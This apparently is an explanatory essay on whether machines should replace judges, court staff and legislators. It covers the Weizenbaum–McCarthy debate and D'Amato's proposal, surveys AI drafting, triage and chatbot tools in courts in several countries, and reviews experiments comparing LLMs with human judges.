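# Should machines replace judges, court staff and legislators, and what human role must remain?

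## What would it mean to replace a judge, a clerk or a legislator with a machine?

A legislature makes general laws, and a court applies them to particular people. The court's central work is adjudication, which means deciding a dispute or a criminal charge by finding the facts, applying the law to them and giving a binding result. Until recently only people could do this work. Replacing them with machines has become a practical question because much of what courts and parliaments do is reading and writing, and large language models (LLMs) can analyse and produce text. LLMs are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them.

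"Replacing a judge" can mean different things. A judge who asks an LLM to summarise a long file has replaced nobody, while a machine judge, meaning an AI system that gives the binding decision in a case with no human deciding it, replaces the judge completely. Many arrangements fall in between, and knowing what judges, clerks and legislators do helps to place them.

### The tasks inside each office

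Suppose a decorator paints a café and invoices the owner for €1,800. The owner refuses to pay because the paint began to peel within a month. The decorator blames a damp wall and files a small claim.

The judge first has to find the facts: what the two agreed, whether the paint peeled, and whether bad work or damp caused it. Then the judge finds the statutes and earlier decisions that govern such contracts and applies them. If the decorator wins, the judge may still have to decide whether the owner pays at once or in instalments. Finally, the judge gives reasons, so that the loser knows why they lost and a higher court can check the decision.

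Finding facts and deciding law overlap. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, D'Amato (1977), a law professor at Northwestern University, pointed out that whether someone behaved "reasonably" is a question of both fact and law. He thought theory could not easily settle who should answer such questions, but a legal system can simply assign them to either the fact-finder or the computer. Two courts that both assign "the law" to a machine could therefore give it quite different amounts of power.

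Court staff receive the decorator's claim, check the form and the fee, sort it by type, list it for a hearing, record what happens there and often draft the order. Some of this paperwork can decide the claim. If a clerk rejects the form for a missing date and the time limit then runs out, the decorator loses without a judge opening the file.

Legislators draft laws, deliberate over them, vote, and answer to voters. A machine could draft a bill that adds interest to every late invoice, and could perhaps set out what traders and café owners would each stand to lose. But a vote counts because of who casts it. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher Moor (1979) separated the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions well, but only one holds the office. Drafting a bill mainly requires ability, but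 voting on it requires power, and answering to voters means that they can take that power away.

### From assistance to a binding decision

Machines can enter the decorator's case by degrees.

| Step | What the machine does | What the judge does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistance | Summarises the emails and photographs, and finds the relevant statute | Decides the claim and writes the judgment |
| Recommendation | Proposes a result: the owner should pay €1,800 | Weighs the proposal and decides |
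| Reviewed draft | Writes the full judgment, with reasons | Reads it, changes it or not, and signs |
| Binding decision | Issues the order to pay | Nothing |

At every step before the last, the judge is an AI-assisted judge, a human who uses AI to summarise, research, draft or recommend but remains the formal decision-maker. Similar steps exist in the court office, where software may suggest a hearing date or set one, and in a parliament, where it may draft a bill, advise a member how to vote, or cast the vote.

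The table makes the steps look more distinct than they are. "Reviewed draft" covers both a judge who studies the photographs before opening the machine's draft and a judge who signs forty drafts in a morning. People tend to accept a machine's answer without enough checking because it is usually right, a tendency known as automation bias. If that tendency is strong enough in a court, the court has reached the bottom row without anyone deciding that it should. Human review of a machine's decision can also come after the decision takes effect. Suppose the order to pay stands unless the café owner asks for a judge. If the owner doesn't ask, perhaps because the letter was confusing, a machine has decided the case.

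### Rules, standards, discretion and formalism

How much a machine would have to do at each step depends on the kind of law in front of it.

A rule fixes the result in advance. For example, a hypothetical rule might require a claim to reach the court within six years of the invoice date, and applying it would only require comparing two dates. Programmers have long been able to turn law of this kind into code. *Logical Judges Challenge Human Judges on the Strange Case of B.C.-Valjean* (2020) reports that Kowalski, Sergot and colleagues ran a significant portion of the 1981 British Nationality Act as a program on a small microcomputer.

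A standard, such as "The decorator must work with reasonable care", leaves the result to judgment. A court would have to decide, for example, whether painting over a slightly damp wall was reasonable care.

Discretion is the power to choose among several lawful outcomes. For example, the law may let a judge order payment either at once or over twelve months. Discretion is easily confused with applying a standard, which requires the judge to look for the single right answer to a vague question.

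Formalism means deciding cases by the stated legal rules alone, without regard to sympathy or the fairness of the result. If the decorator files a day late after a week in hospital, and the statute makes no exception, a formalist judge dismisses the claim. Many people expect machines to decide this way. In Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), the law professor Ryan Calo predicted that a mechanical judge would be "extremely conservative", reading the law's text and considering nothing outside it. He said an algorithm could have produced the Supreme Court's decisions in *Dred Scott*, which denied citizenship to Black Americans, or *Korematsu*, which upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans, and would not have detected the error decades later.

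That is a fair description of a program built from written rules, but it fits a system that learns from past judgments less well. If earlier judges relaxed the time limit for claimants in hospital, such a system may well relax it too.

Standards also make it harder to tell whether a machine decides well. Moor compared picking winning horses with grading students. A bettor can be judged by their record alone, without hearing their reasons. There is no such record of "correct" grades, so one has to examine the professor's justification for each. Moor put judicial decisions in the same class as grades, so counting a machine judge's correct results could never be a sufficient test.

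### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and D'Amato

The modern form of the question comes from a dispute about psychotherapy. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. As D'Amato retells it, Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched the program develop for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists proposed automated therapy for several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in which he argued against giving computers tasks that belong to people.

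Judging was one of the tasks Weizenbaum thought people should not give to computers. In a passage that Moor reproduces, he considered people who ask what judges or psychiatrists know "that we cannot tell a computer", and called the mere asking "a monstrous obscenity". Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes reach correct ones, but objected that they would do so on bases no human being should accept. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, traces this objection to the distinction between calculation and judgment that runs through Weizenbaum's book. For Weizenbaum, a decision reached by logic alone, with only one possible outcome, was a calculation and did not deserve the word "judgment". He also argued that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, people ought not to give them work that demands wisdom.

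John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, attacked Weizenbaum's book in a review. The letters the two men then exchanged never mention courts, but they debate the underlying question of whether a computer can fully understand human affairs. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) saw no upper bound on how intelligent a computer might become, but argued that its intelligence must remain alien to some range of human affairs because it learns about the world through different experiences from a human being's. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered that people who can neither see nor hear have very different experiences from other people, yet develop surprisingly similar views of the world. His example somewhat weakens Weizenbaum's argument, since it shows that understanding can survive the loss of a great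 deal of ordinary experience. It doesn't settle the matter, because those people still have human bodies, families and fears, and a computer has none of them.

Moor objected instead that Weizenbaum never made clear whether "bases" meant the machine's internal workings or the justifications it can offer, and never showed that either must always be unacceptable. Moor thought it at least conceivable that a computer could one day justify its rulings as well as human experts do, and he held that only testing would show whether it could.

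In 1977, D'Amato imagined replacing judges with computers, as a thought experiment about whether law can ever bind judges. The article assumes without proof that legal theory has made the law completely determinable, so that even the hardest case has an answer, and that a computer would reduce judicial discretion to zero. An operator types in the facts, and the computer returns a number. The plaintiff wins if the number is positive, and the defendant wins if it is negative. A number near zero means that the law is closely divided. The computer calculates the number by multiple regression, a statistical method that here measures whether the new facts are closer to those of past cases that plaintiffs won or to those of cases that defendants won. A higher court could review every case that scores between −0.05 and 0.05.

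The proposal was more cautious than the title. D'Amato would have started with procedure, jurisdiction and choice of law (which state's law governs a dispute), where litigation is expensive and a mistake seemed to do little harm. He considered criminal trials the worst place to begin. Small claims were also unsuitable because they usually turn on disputed facts, and D'Amato thought no computer then in prospect could tell true from false. The café case, which depends on a dispute about a damp wall, is the kind he left out. For questions of public policy, he preferred the computer to decide first and a judge to second-guess it.

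The drawbacks D'Amato listed included precedents that stop developing, a sense of dehumanisation, and the chance of bizarre results from a machine without empathy. The benefits were cheap, quick and consistent decisions, and impartiality, since a computer has no bias unless somebody programs it in. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the design, because the machine learns from past rulings and the relevant facts for choice of law include the parties' residence and nationality. If earlier judges favoured locals, the regression would reproduce that bias without anyone having programmed it in.

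Later writers considered both the "can" and the "should" in D'Amato's title but gave more attention to the "should". The legal scholar Aernout Schmidt adopted the working hypothesis that computers can adjudicate and asked whether they should.

### The argument for keeping decisions human

Weizenbaum's book does not present a tidy argument, but Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced it to two premises and a conclusion. The premises are that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons and that computers can never fully understand human problems. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require such understanding. The present-day case against all-machine courts and legislatures can be laid out in the same way.

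1. An all-machine court or legislature has no human input into its decisions.
2. Nobody can see how it reaches them.
3. Decisions that affect people need both human input and visibility.
4. They also need accountability: an identifiable person or body must explain the decision and can face correction, sanction or removal for it. An all-machine institution has nobody in that position.
5. Only a human who makes the decision can supply these things.

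Therefore decisions that affect people must stay human-made.

The fifth line is necessary because without it the argument shows only that an institution should not be all machine, which would still allow machines to make many of its decisions with people around them.

An opponent of the premise about human input would have to show that earlier human input is enough. People wrote the contract law and decided the cases from which the system learned, and the decorator and the café owner supplied the evidence. This reply doesn't address a stronger version of the premise. Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even an AI system that correctly predicted a good judge's ruling would do so through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, so its output would not rest on the kind of rationale that a valid judgment needs. An opponent of this version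 would have to show either that a machine's decision can rest on legal reasons, or that a judgment requires only stated reasons that others can check.

Open justice is the principle that courts work in public and give reasons, so that people can see justice being done. A defender of machine courts would need to show that they could meet this principle at least as well as human courts do, by publishing their evidence, reasoning and record of errors. Human judges are not transparent either. D'Amato thought they were very good at dressing up a result in suitable legal phrases.

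The claim that decisions need these things at all is about values. The opposing view is that courts and legislatures owe people good decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Its defenders have to show that machines decide well and that a person who gets a correct decision from a machine has lost nothing that matters. They also need to explain legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a decision as binding even when they disagree with it. One counterexample would disprove the claim that every decision needs these things, and applying a filing deadline may be one. Buchanan observed of voting that it is sometimes better to treat people as anonymous entities than as whole persons, and the same may be true of a court applying a deadline. The opposing view looks harder to defend for legislation. Moor was otherwise willing to let computers decide whatever they could be shown to decide better,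 but he made an exception for basic goals and values and the priorities among them, and setting those priorities is a large part of what a legislature does.

To rebut the premise about accountability, an opponent would have to name the person or body who answers for the error when the machine wrongly orders the café owner to pay, and show that they can explain the order, correct it and face consequences. Moor held that a computer can cause a decision but bears no legal or moral responsibility for it, and concluded that the people who delegate to it have a continuing duty to ask how competent it is and why they are using it. If a ministry or a court president really carried that duty, the premise would fail. According to Buchanan's summary, Weizenbaum worried that decision-makers of all sorts stop feeling responsible once a program decides.

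The fifth premise is false if some mixed arrangement works, such as D'Amato's judge who second-guesses the computer. Besides having the right to overrule the machine, the judge would have to meet Buchanan's test of a competent user, which is to understand the basis of its decisions and be willing to overrule it. The judge's changes would also have to improve the decisions. Moor imagined computer-driven cars that have far more accidents when a human takes the wheel. Similarly, if judges who alter a machine's drafts mostly make them worse, a court that kept their input would issue more wrong judgments.

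## Which work of judges and court staff do machines already do?

Courts use machines to search case law, sort appeals, transcribe hearings and draft judgments. As of late 2026, a human still signs the result in almost every system whose workings are public. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) describes a review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen of Stanford University, who found that courts already use AI for administrative and judicial tasks, mostly without attracting notice.

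The systems below run roughly from those that leave most of the decision to a person to those that leave least.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | Who makes it binding | Cases handled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frauke, Frankfurt | Pleadings in air passenger claims | Flight details and suggested passages of text | A judge | Unclear |
| ASSIS, Rio de Janeiro | Case file and earlier rulings | Summaries and draft decisions | A judge | Unclear |
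| Taiwan's drafting system | Details of a drink-driving or fraud case | A draft judgment | A judge | Unclear; trial planned for 2023 |
| AI Arbitrator, United States | Both sides' written arguments and evidence | An analysis and a draft award | A human arbitrator | One on the docket in February 2026 |
| Xiao Zhi 3.0, Hangzhou | Filings and evidence | Case analysis and draft documents | A judge, though accounts conflict | Unclear |
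| Estonia's payment orders | A creditor's electronic form | An order to pay | A court official | Unclear |
| England's automatic convictions | A defendant's online guilty plea | A conviction and a fixed fine | Nobody | None by mid-2025 |

Usage counts are scarce, so a launch announcement is weak evidence that a tool now handles many cases.

### Tools that prepare a judge's decision

German courts near airports receive many nearly identical claims. Particle News reports that 19 of them took in more than 121,000 passenger compensation cases in 2025, including 19,374 in Frankfurt. The Frankfurt local court and IBM developed a program called Frauke, which extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay from the pleadings. It then offers standard passages for the judgment, and the judge chooses among them. It is unclear how many of Frankfurt's cases pass through Frauke.

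Air passenger claims suit this treatment because European law fixes the compensation mostly by rule, based on the distance flown and the length of the delay. The airline's usual defence, that "extraordinary circumstances" caused the delay, rests on a standard rather than a rule, so the judge still has to decide whether it applies.

Some American judges have used LLMs on a single question within a case. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, had to consider whether installing a ground-level trampoline counts as "landscaping". *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes how he asked ChatGPT and other models about the word's ordinary meaning and concluded that LLMs are worth consulting alongside dictionaries. The majority resolved the appeal without deciding what the word meant. In a later case, Newsom questioned three models ten times each. Their answers varied, but he still found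 the models useful for phrases that dictionaries don't list.

Judges in Washington, D.C. were more doubtful when they considered whether ChatGPT could show what people commonly know about leaving a dog in a hot car. Ho objects in the Verge article that Newsom treated the models as a way to look up American English, when their makers train and tune them to produce a particular kind of output. If Ho is right, asking ten times measures the model's consistency and reveals little about how people use the word.

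American criminal courts have used risk assessment tools for much longer. These tools estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Ferrari and colleagues cite one count by which courts in all but four states use them before trial. The tool produces a score, and the judge decides on bail or the sentence.

### Drafts that a person signs

The most detailed public account of machine-drafted rulings comes from outside the courts. In arbitration, two parties agree to be bound by a private decision-maker's ruling on their dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers such cases, opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 to two-party construction disputes that need only documents, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

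Both sides must opt in. They submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and the software summarises each submission for its author to correct. It then writes a timeline and a summary of the whole case, and both sides can comment on them. Next, it analyses the main issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the analysis. The software then drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page confirms that the parties see neither the issues analysis nor the draft award, so the loser can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

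The AAA insists that only the human decides, but Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) says the parties consent to a preliminary AI decision, which a human then reviews, revises and validates. The software also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. Both descriptions fit the same procedure, and which is more accurate depends on whether the arbitrator studies the evidence before reading the AI's draft.

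The decorator and the café owner could in principle use this service, since theirs is a construction dispute of a sort. But there is no hearing, so the arbitrator would never question either of them about the damp wall. The AAA trained its model on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards. This training may help the model identify which photographs and invoices matter, but it can't make up for evidence that nobody recorded.

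The tool has had very little use, at least at the start. It had one case on its docket in February 2026, according to Spoken Goods' *Decoder with Nilay Patel*, a summary of an interview that month with Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who then headed the AAA. The AAA took in 580,000 cases overall in 2025, according to the American Arbitration Association's *The World’s Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*. The AAA has since opened the tool to commercial disputes and advertises cost savings of 35–45% and resolution 20–25% faster. It gives no case count for these figures. They also come from disputes in which both sides volunteered, and people who can agree on a procedure may be easier to deal with in other ways.

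Arbitrators can also use AI without any official system. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, described in Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*, a claimant asked a federal court in California to cancel an award, arguing that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The claimant alleged that the arbitrator had talked of using ChatGPT to write an article, wanted to finish before a trip, and soon produced a 29-page award containing facts that nobody had presented. The court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction without considering the allegation. A Canadian decision did set aside an award for over-reliance on AI, as Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reported in June 2026. Law360 asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no invented citations or similar blunders. Usually nobody could, so the known cases are probably the careless ones.

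In August 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, announced a system it planned to use for drafting in criminal cases of drink-driving and assisting fraud. Welch reports in *Taiwan’s AI Courts + Taipei Meetup Sept 5* that the Judicial Yuan built the system with Chunghwa Telecom, and that it could fill in the facts of the crime and write the reasons for the verdict. An anonymous source told the Taipei Times (2023) that the developers had trained an existing language model, MT5, on rulings from 1996 to 2021. The source also said that criminal judges each handled nearly 60 cases a month, a quarter of them drink-driving, and that judges liked the early results.

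Winkler Partners' *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting* stresses that judges would still find the facts, apply the law and set the sentence. That is a little hard to reconcile with a draft that already contains the facts and the reasons, because in practice a judge could find the facts just by leaving that part of the draft unchanged.

Lawyers and reform groups objected before the system's trial run finished. The Taipei Times (2023) reported in September that they wanted the Judicial Yuan to explain publicly how the system would work and how it would prevent mistaken or biased rulings. It is unclear whether judges ever came to use it every day. *The Limits of Generative AI in the Drafting of Judicial Documents* (Liu, 2026), a Taiwanese master's thesis, still treats it as an open question whether generative AI may help to write judgments at all, which suggests that judges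 were not regularly signing machine drafts.

Brazil has gone further, under pressure from a heavy caseload. Its courts had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023, and the average judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, which Ferrari and colleagues calculate as 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour for each ruling, before counting hearings and procedural orders.

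Several Brazilian courts have built their own drafting tools. A judge in Rio de Janeiro can ask ASSIS for a summary or a draft decision, which it produces from the case file and earlier rulings. The labour courts have a similar system, ChatJT. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters, uses Logos to help draft rulings. At the Supreme Court, MARIA writes summaries and headnotes that the justices edit. Many judges had already begun using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on their own initiative, often with personal subscriptions.

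Since 2025, national rules have required a person to review AI-written text before it enters a decision, and have forbidden judges to ask generative AI what the outcome should be. The second rule is difficult to apply to a drafting tool. A draft judgment must include an outcome, so a judge who requests a draft before choosing one is in effect asking the AI to decide. Requiring judges to enter the result first would fix this, but the tool would then save less time.

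Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, served on the working group behind these rules. Her account of the tools is therefore well informed, but it is an insider's description and doesn't measure the quality of the drafts.

### Systems that make disagreement costly

Officially, judges in Brazil and Taiwan may ignore the draft. Some Chinese systems pressure judges to follow it.

China has about thirty times as many court cases as in 1978 but only about three times as many judges. Since 2015 its courts have used what Ferrari and colleagues call the Same Type Case Reference system. A judge uploads a complaint or hearing record, and the software retrieves similar past cases. Versions vary by province, but the system can suggest an outcome, calculate an expected sentence and draft the judgment. It is also meant to supervise ordinary judges and narrow their discretion.

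FaXin, a national model that China's Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, reportedly sends an alert for supervisory review whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation. It also records and time-stamps each action for use in the judge's performance review. The parties see the judgment but not the data or algorithm behind it. Ferrari and colleagues take these details from a forthcoming manuscript by Ernest Lim and Ilya Akdemir. Their Chinese material as a whole relies on public documents and secondary sources, so this account is less well supported than the Brazilian one.

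If this account is accurate, the judge's signature means less than it would in Frankfurt. A German judge who dislikes a suggested paragraph can choose another, but a Chinese judge who dislikes a recommendation has to weigh the merits of the case against a supervisor's attention and their own career. The decisions judges make under this pressure also become training data for later versions of the system, so a mistake that most judges went along with would then look like settled practice.

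The effect may be smaller than the design suggests. Shanghai's System 206, which checks evidence and helps judges find facts in criminal cases, was built with similar aims, but studies found that its benefits were uneven and that courts used it mostly in simple, high-volume cases.

### Is there a court where no human decides?

The best-known example, Estonia's "robot judge", is false. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing one to decide small claims of up to €7,000, and newspapers and academic articles repeated the story. In 2022 Estonia's Ministry of Justice published a correction, saying that it was not developing an AI judge to replace human ones and had never had such a project.

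Estonia has partly automated its procedure for payment orders. A creditor files an electronic form, software handles much of the processing, and a court official issues the order if the debtor doesn't object. An objection ends the quick procedure, and the dispute can then go to a judge.

China's supposed robot judges are harder to rule out. Ferrari and colleagues repeat a claim from the legal literature that a "robojudge" in the Hangzhou system can decide e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes. That system, Xiao Zhi 3.0, analyses filings, evaluates evidence and drafts documents, and in one widely publicised case it helped take a dispute from start to finish in under half an hour. Some judges who disagree with such a system must explain why in writing, which implies that a human still makes the final decision. Ferrari and colleagues also conclude that Chinese courts still require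 human oversight of critical functions, but they add that nobody knows how many decisions involve AI, or whether the parties can refuse it. The "robojudge" therefore seems to assist human judges heavily rather than replace them, though some rulings may be fully automatic.

England has passed a law that explicitly lets software convict and fine people without a human deciding the case. Under the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, an adult charged with a minor offence that can't lead to prison may plead guilty online and accept an automatic conviction and a standard fine. The government proposed to start with people who travel on trains or trams without a ticket or fish without a licence. This part of the Act takes effect only when ministers bring it into force, and the scheme was still not running in mid-2025.

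Even once the machine is in use, its cases will require little judgment, because the defendant will have admitted the offence and the law fixes the penalty. Nobody needs to resolve disputed facts or interpret a standard. The same is true of an Estonian payment order when the debtor doesn't object. Automation has come closest to replacing judges in cases where the parties dispute nothing.

An uncontested claim may still be unsound, however. When a defendant fails to respond, an American court can enter a default judgment for the other side. The Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford researchers on a tool to check whether such judgments are legally justified. Early results suggest that the tool may find errors in up to 10% of cases, compared with 1% for human review. In an eviction case, for example, the landlord might have served the papers improperly or miscalculated the damages.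 The figures are preliminary, but they cast doubt on whether uncontested cases can safely be processed automatically, even with a human reviewer. A second machine may be a better safeguard.

### Automating the court office

Most litigants deal with court staff long before a judge considers their case, and some never reach a judge. Clerical work looks routine, so courts automate it with much less argument. In guidance summarised by Ferrari and colleagues, a group of American judges and lawyers recommends AI for scheduling, court notices, translating documents and transcribing hearings.

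Since 2016 the courts of Palm Beach County, Florida, have used software to process filings. It extracts data from incoming documents, fills in the docket (the official list of events in a case) and publishes the result. According to reports from the county, the system has made processing four times as fast, reduced errors and saved about $2.5 million a year.

Suppose the café owner answers the decorator's claim with a letter headed "About your invoice", which explains that the paint peeled. A clerk who reads it will probably recognise it as a defence. If software files it as general correspondence, the claim appears undefended and the decorator can ask for a default judgment. The owner can then lose without anyone deciding that the defence fails. A tired clerk can make the same mistake, but a faulty classification rule repeats it in every similar case until somebody notices, and people who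 don't know what a defence should look like are the least likely to notice.

Machines also sort appeals, a task that carries more power. VICTOR, which Brazil's Supreme Court introduced in 2019, flags appeals that may raise one of 28 constitutional themes, because the court only hears issues of sufficiently wide importance. A civil servant makes the final classification of every appeal, including those VICTOR marks "inconclusive". Athos, at the Superior Court of Justice, groups appeals that raise similar questions so that one binding precedent can settle them all. This saves a great deal of work when the grouping is right, but an appeal that differs from the others in some important detail may be decided by a precedent that doesn't fit it.

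Ferrari and colleagues say Athos helped reduce caseloads. By mid-2021 more than 350,000 cases had ended in the lower courts through settlements, withdrawals or decisions not to appeal. Some of those would have ended there without Athos, so the figure is an upper limit on its effect.

Xiao Zhi already schedules hearings, a job known as listing. Listing can affect who wins, though it too seems harmless. A program that fills cancelled slots at two days' notice would keep a courtroom busy, but a litigant who can't get off work that quickly may miss the hearing and lose. A human listing officer can make an exception after a phone call. A program can do so only if somebody anticipated the exception or left a way to reach a person.

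Transcription matters because a higher court usually relies on the written record of what witnesses said. System 206 transcribes speech during hearings and labels each speaker as judge, prosecutor or defendant. South Korea's courts have planned a system that would transcribe audio, search the law and review the issues, according to Asia Business Daily's *Summary of Case Issues... Court Develops 'Trial Support AI'*. A dropped "not" in a transcript can reverse the meaning of a witness's evidence, but the court can correct the error if it keeps the recording.

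Errors in interpreting are harder to correct, because the judge acts on the translation at once. Suppose the café owner speaks Spanish and says of the day the work was done, "Estaba húmeda". This means "It was damp", where "it" could be the wall (*la pared*) or the paint (*la pintura*), since both nouns are feminine. If the wall was damp, the remark supports the decorator's explanation. An interpreter who noticed the ambiguity would ask the judge for permission to clarify it. A translation program that chose "The wall was damp" without flagging the ambiguity would have supplied the main finding of fact in the case.

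Machine interpreting may still be the better option where the alternative is waiting six months for an interpreter or having a relative interpret as best they can. But a court that calls the task clerical is unlikely to check the translation as carefully as it checks evidence.

### When law clerks and interns use AI

Judges delegated writing long before LLMs. Wang (2026), in *Judicial Reform Foundation Calls for Institutionalizing Judge Assistants' Drafting of Judgments*, reports a Taiwanese reform group's complaint that drafting judgments has become a core task for some judges' assistants, though it is not part of their official duties. Some judges have handed over the whole process. In their courts, replacing an assistant's draft with a machine's would not reduce the work the judge does. The objection that judges should do the writing themselves therefore applies equally to much existing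 practice.

In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew or replaced rulings after their assistants had relied on machines. In New Jersey, Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misreported outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public schools. The original order named parties who weren't in the case and misquoted the law.

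Both judges explained themselves in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who released the letters in October 2025. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission and against the policy of the judge's office. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the documents had gone out before the usual checks. Ferrari and colleagues report that Grassley called on the judiciary to adopt firmer rules on AI.

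Staff delegated the work to a machine without either judge having chosen to do so, and the parties could not tell this from the signed documents. The errors came to light because they were glaring and because the losing side's lawyers had good reason to check. An invented precedent might well survive in a case where neither party has a lawyer. This has happened even where an appeal was available. In 2025, a Georgia appeals court found that a trial court had relied on an order citing cases that did not exist.

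Surveys suggest that judges and court staff often use AI before their institutions have prepared for it. In a UNESCO (2024) survey of 563 people who work in justice systems across 96 countries, including judges, prosecutors and lawyers, 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% had received guidelines or training from their organisation. In a 2025 survey of 443 judges and court professionals in American state and local courts, by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, 17% said their court was using generative AI. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since one survey asked about individuals and the other about courts. People also choose whether to answer such surveys. Use is probably higher in late 2026, since the technology changes fast.

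### What a litigant loses when nobody is at the counter

In more than 75% of civil claims in American state courts, at least one side has no lawyer. The court's help desk may be the only source of guidance for people without lawyers, and courts are increasingly putting chatbots there. Miami's SANDI answers questions about family cases and directs users to the right forms. New Mexico's CLARA speaks several languages and is available at a kiosk or online. Nevada has commissioned a chatbot that offers guidance in more than 50 languages, and Alaska has been developing one so that people don't have to search through 220 pages of the court's website.

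A litigant who works during office hours, lives four hours from the courthouse or speaks little English plainly gains from this. Low-income Americans get no help, or too little, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems, so for many of them the alternative to a chatbot is a web page. Human clerks in American courts may explain procedure but must not give legal advice, and similar limits apply to the chatbots.

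A clerk can notice problems that a person doesn't ask about. Someone who asks where to find a form for "more time" may be holding an eviction order that takes effect tomorrow, and a clerk who sees the order will know that the person has a more urgent problem than finding the form. A chatbot responds to the question as typed. A good one would ask whether there is a deadline, but the user would still have to understand which of several dates on the document matters.

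Automated advice can also prevent a case from being filed. During the pandemic a federal court in Brazil launched Fale com a Ju ("Talk to Ju"), a WhatsApp assistant that explained who qualified for emergency aid. It helped people avoid the documentation mistakes behind mass refusals, and it reduced unnecessary claims. dpa-AFX (2025) reports that a German government portal uses standard questions to check whether air passengers might be owed compensation, then helps them write a claim. To submit it online they need a digital identity and an official electronic mailbox, so the passengers least comfortable with computers may not manage it.

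These tools spare people hopeless lawsuits. But if one wrongly tells a passenger that there is no claim, the passenger doesn't sue, so there is no court file and no decision to appeal. A clerk can give a wrong answer too, but usually to one person at a time, while a tool can repeat the same error to many people.

The usual measures of success don't detect this kind of failure. Miami's court reported a 94% fall in live chats with staff after it introduced SANDI. Nearly everyone may have got the answer they needed, or many people may have given up looking for a human. To tell which, the court would have to count how many users later filed the right form, met their deadline and turned up for the hearing.

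## Do machines decide cases as well as judges?

Recent LLMs reach the correct answer more reliably than American federal judges do when the law gives one clear answer and the facts are already written down. It is much harder to say who does better when the law leaves room for judgment. The models' decisions can change with the wording of the question, the order of the evidence and the skill of the advocates, and researchers disagree about what counts as a correct decision.

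Most of the evidence comes from experiments on written cases. Researchers prepare several versions of one case that differ in a single detail, give each participant one version, and see whether the detail changes the result.

### A war crimes appeal

The best-known comparison started as a study of human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether an earlier decision, or precedent, supported the lower court's ruling. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who upheld the ruling differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Only 31 judges took part, so that gap represents the decisions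 of about seven judges.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared these judges with 91 students at elite American law schools and found the opposite pattern in the students, who were influenced by precedent but not by sympathy.

GPT-4o decided like the students. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) found that precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. They then tried to make it decide more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of *Judge AI* written by Claude and edited by Posner and Saran, describes some of their attempts. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it to take sympathy into account. Its answers included the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

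Following the precedent closely may be a mistake rather than a sign of better judging, because Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, and a good lawyer may give a weak precedent little weight. The comparison also favors GPT-4o on consistency. Repeated runs of one model are closer to one judge deciding the same appeal many times than to 31 different judges, who will vary more. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its result is now mostly of historical interest.

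### A car accident in one of two states

A later experiment tested newer models on choice of law, one of the areas where D'Amato proposed in 1977 to start replacing judges. In these cases the court has to decide which state's law applies, for example when two Nebraska residents collide in Kansas and only one of the two states caps damages.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case of this kind. Some judges had to decide as a court in Wyoming, which follows the rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. Others had to decide as a court in South Dakota, which uses a standard under which the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute governs. Klerman and Spamann also varied where the accident happened, where the parties lived, and which side was more sympathetic.

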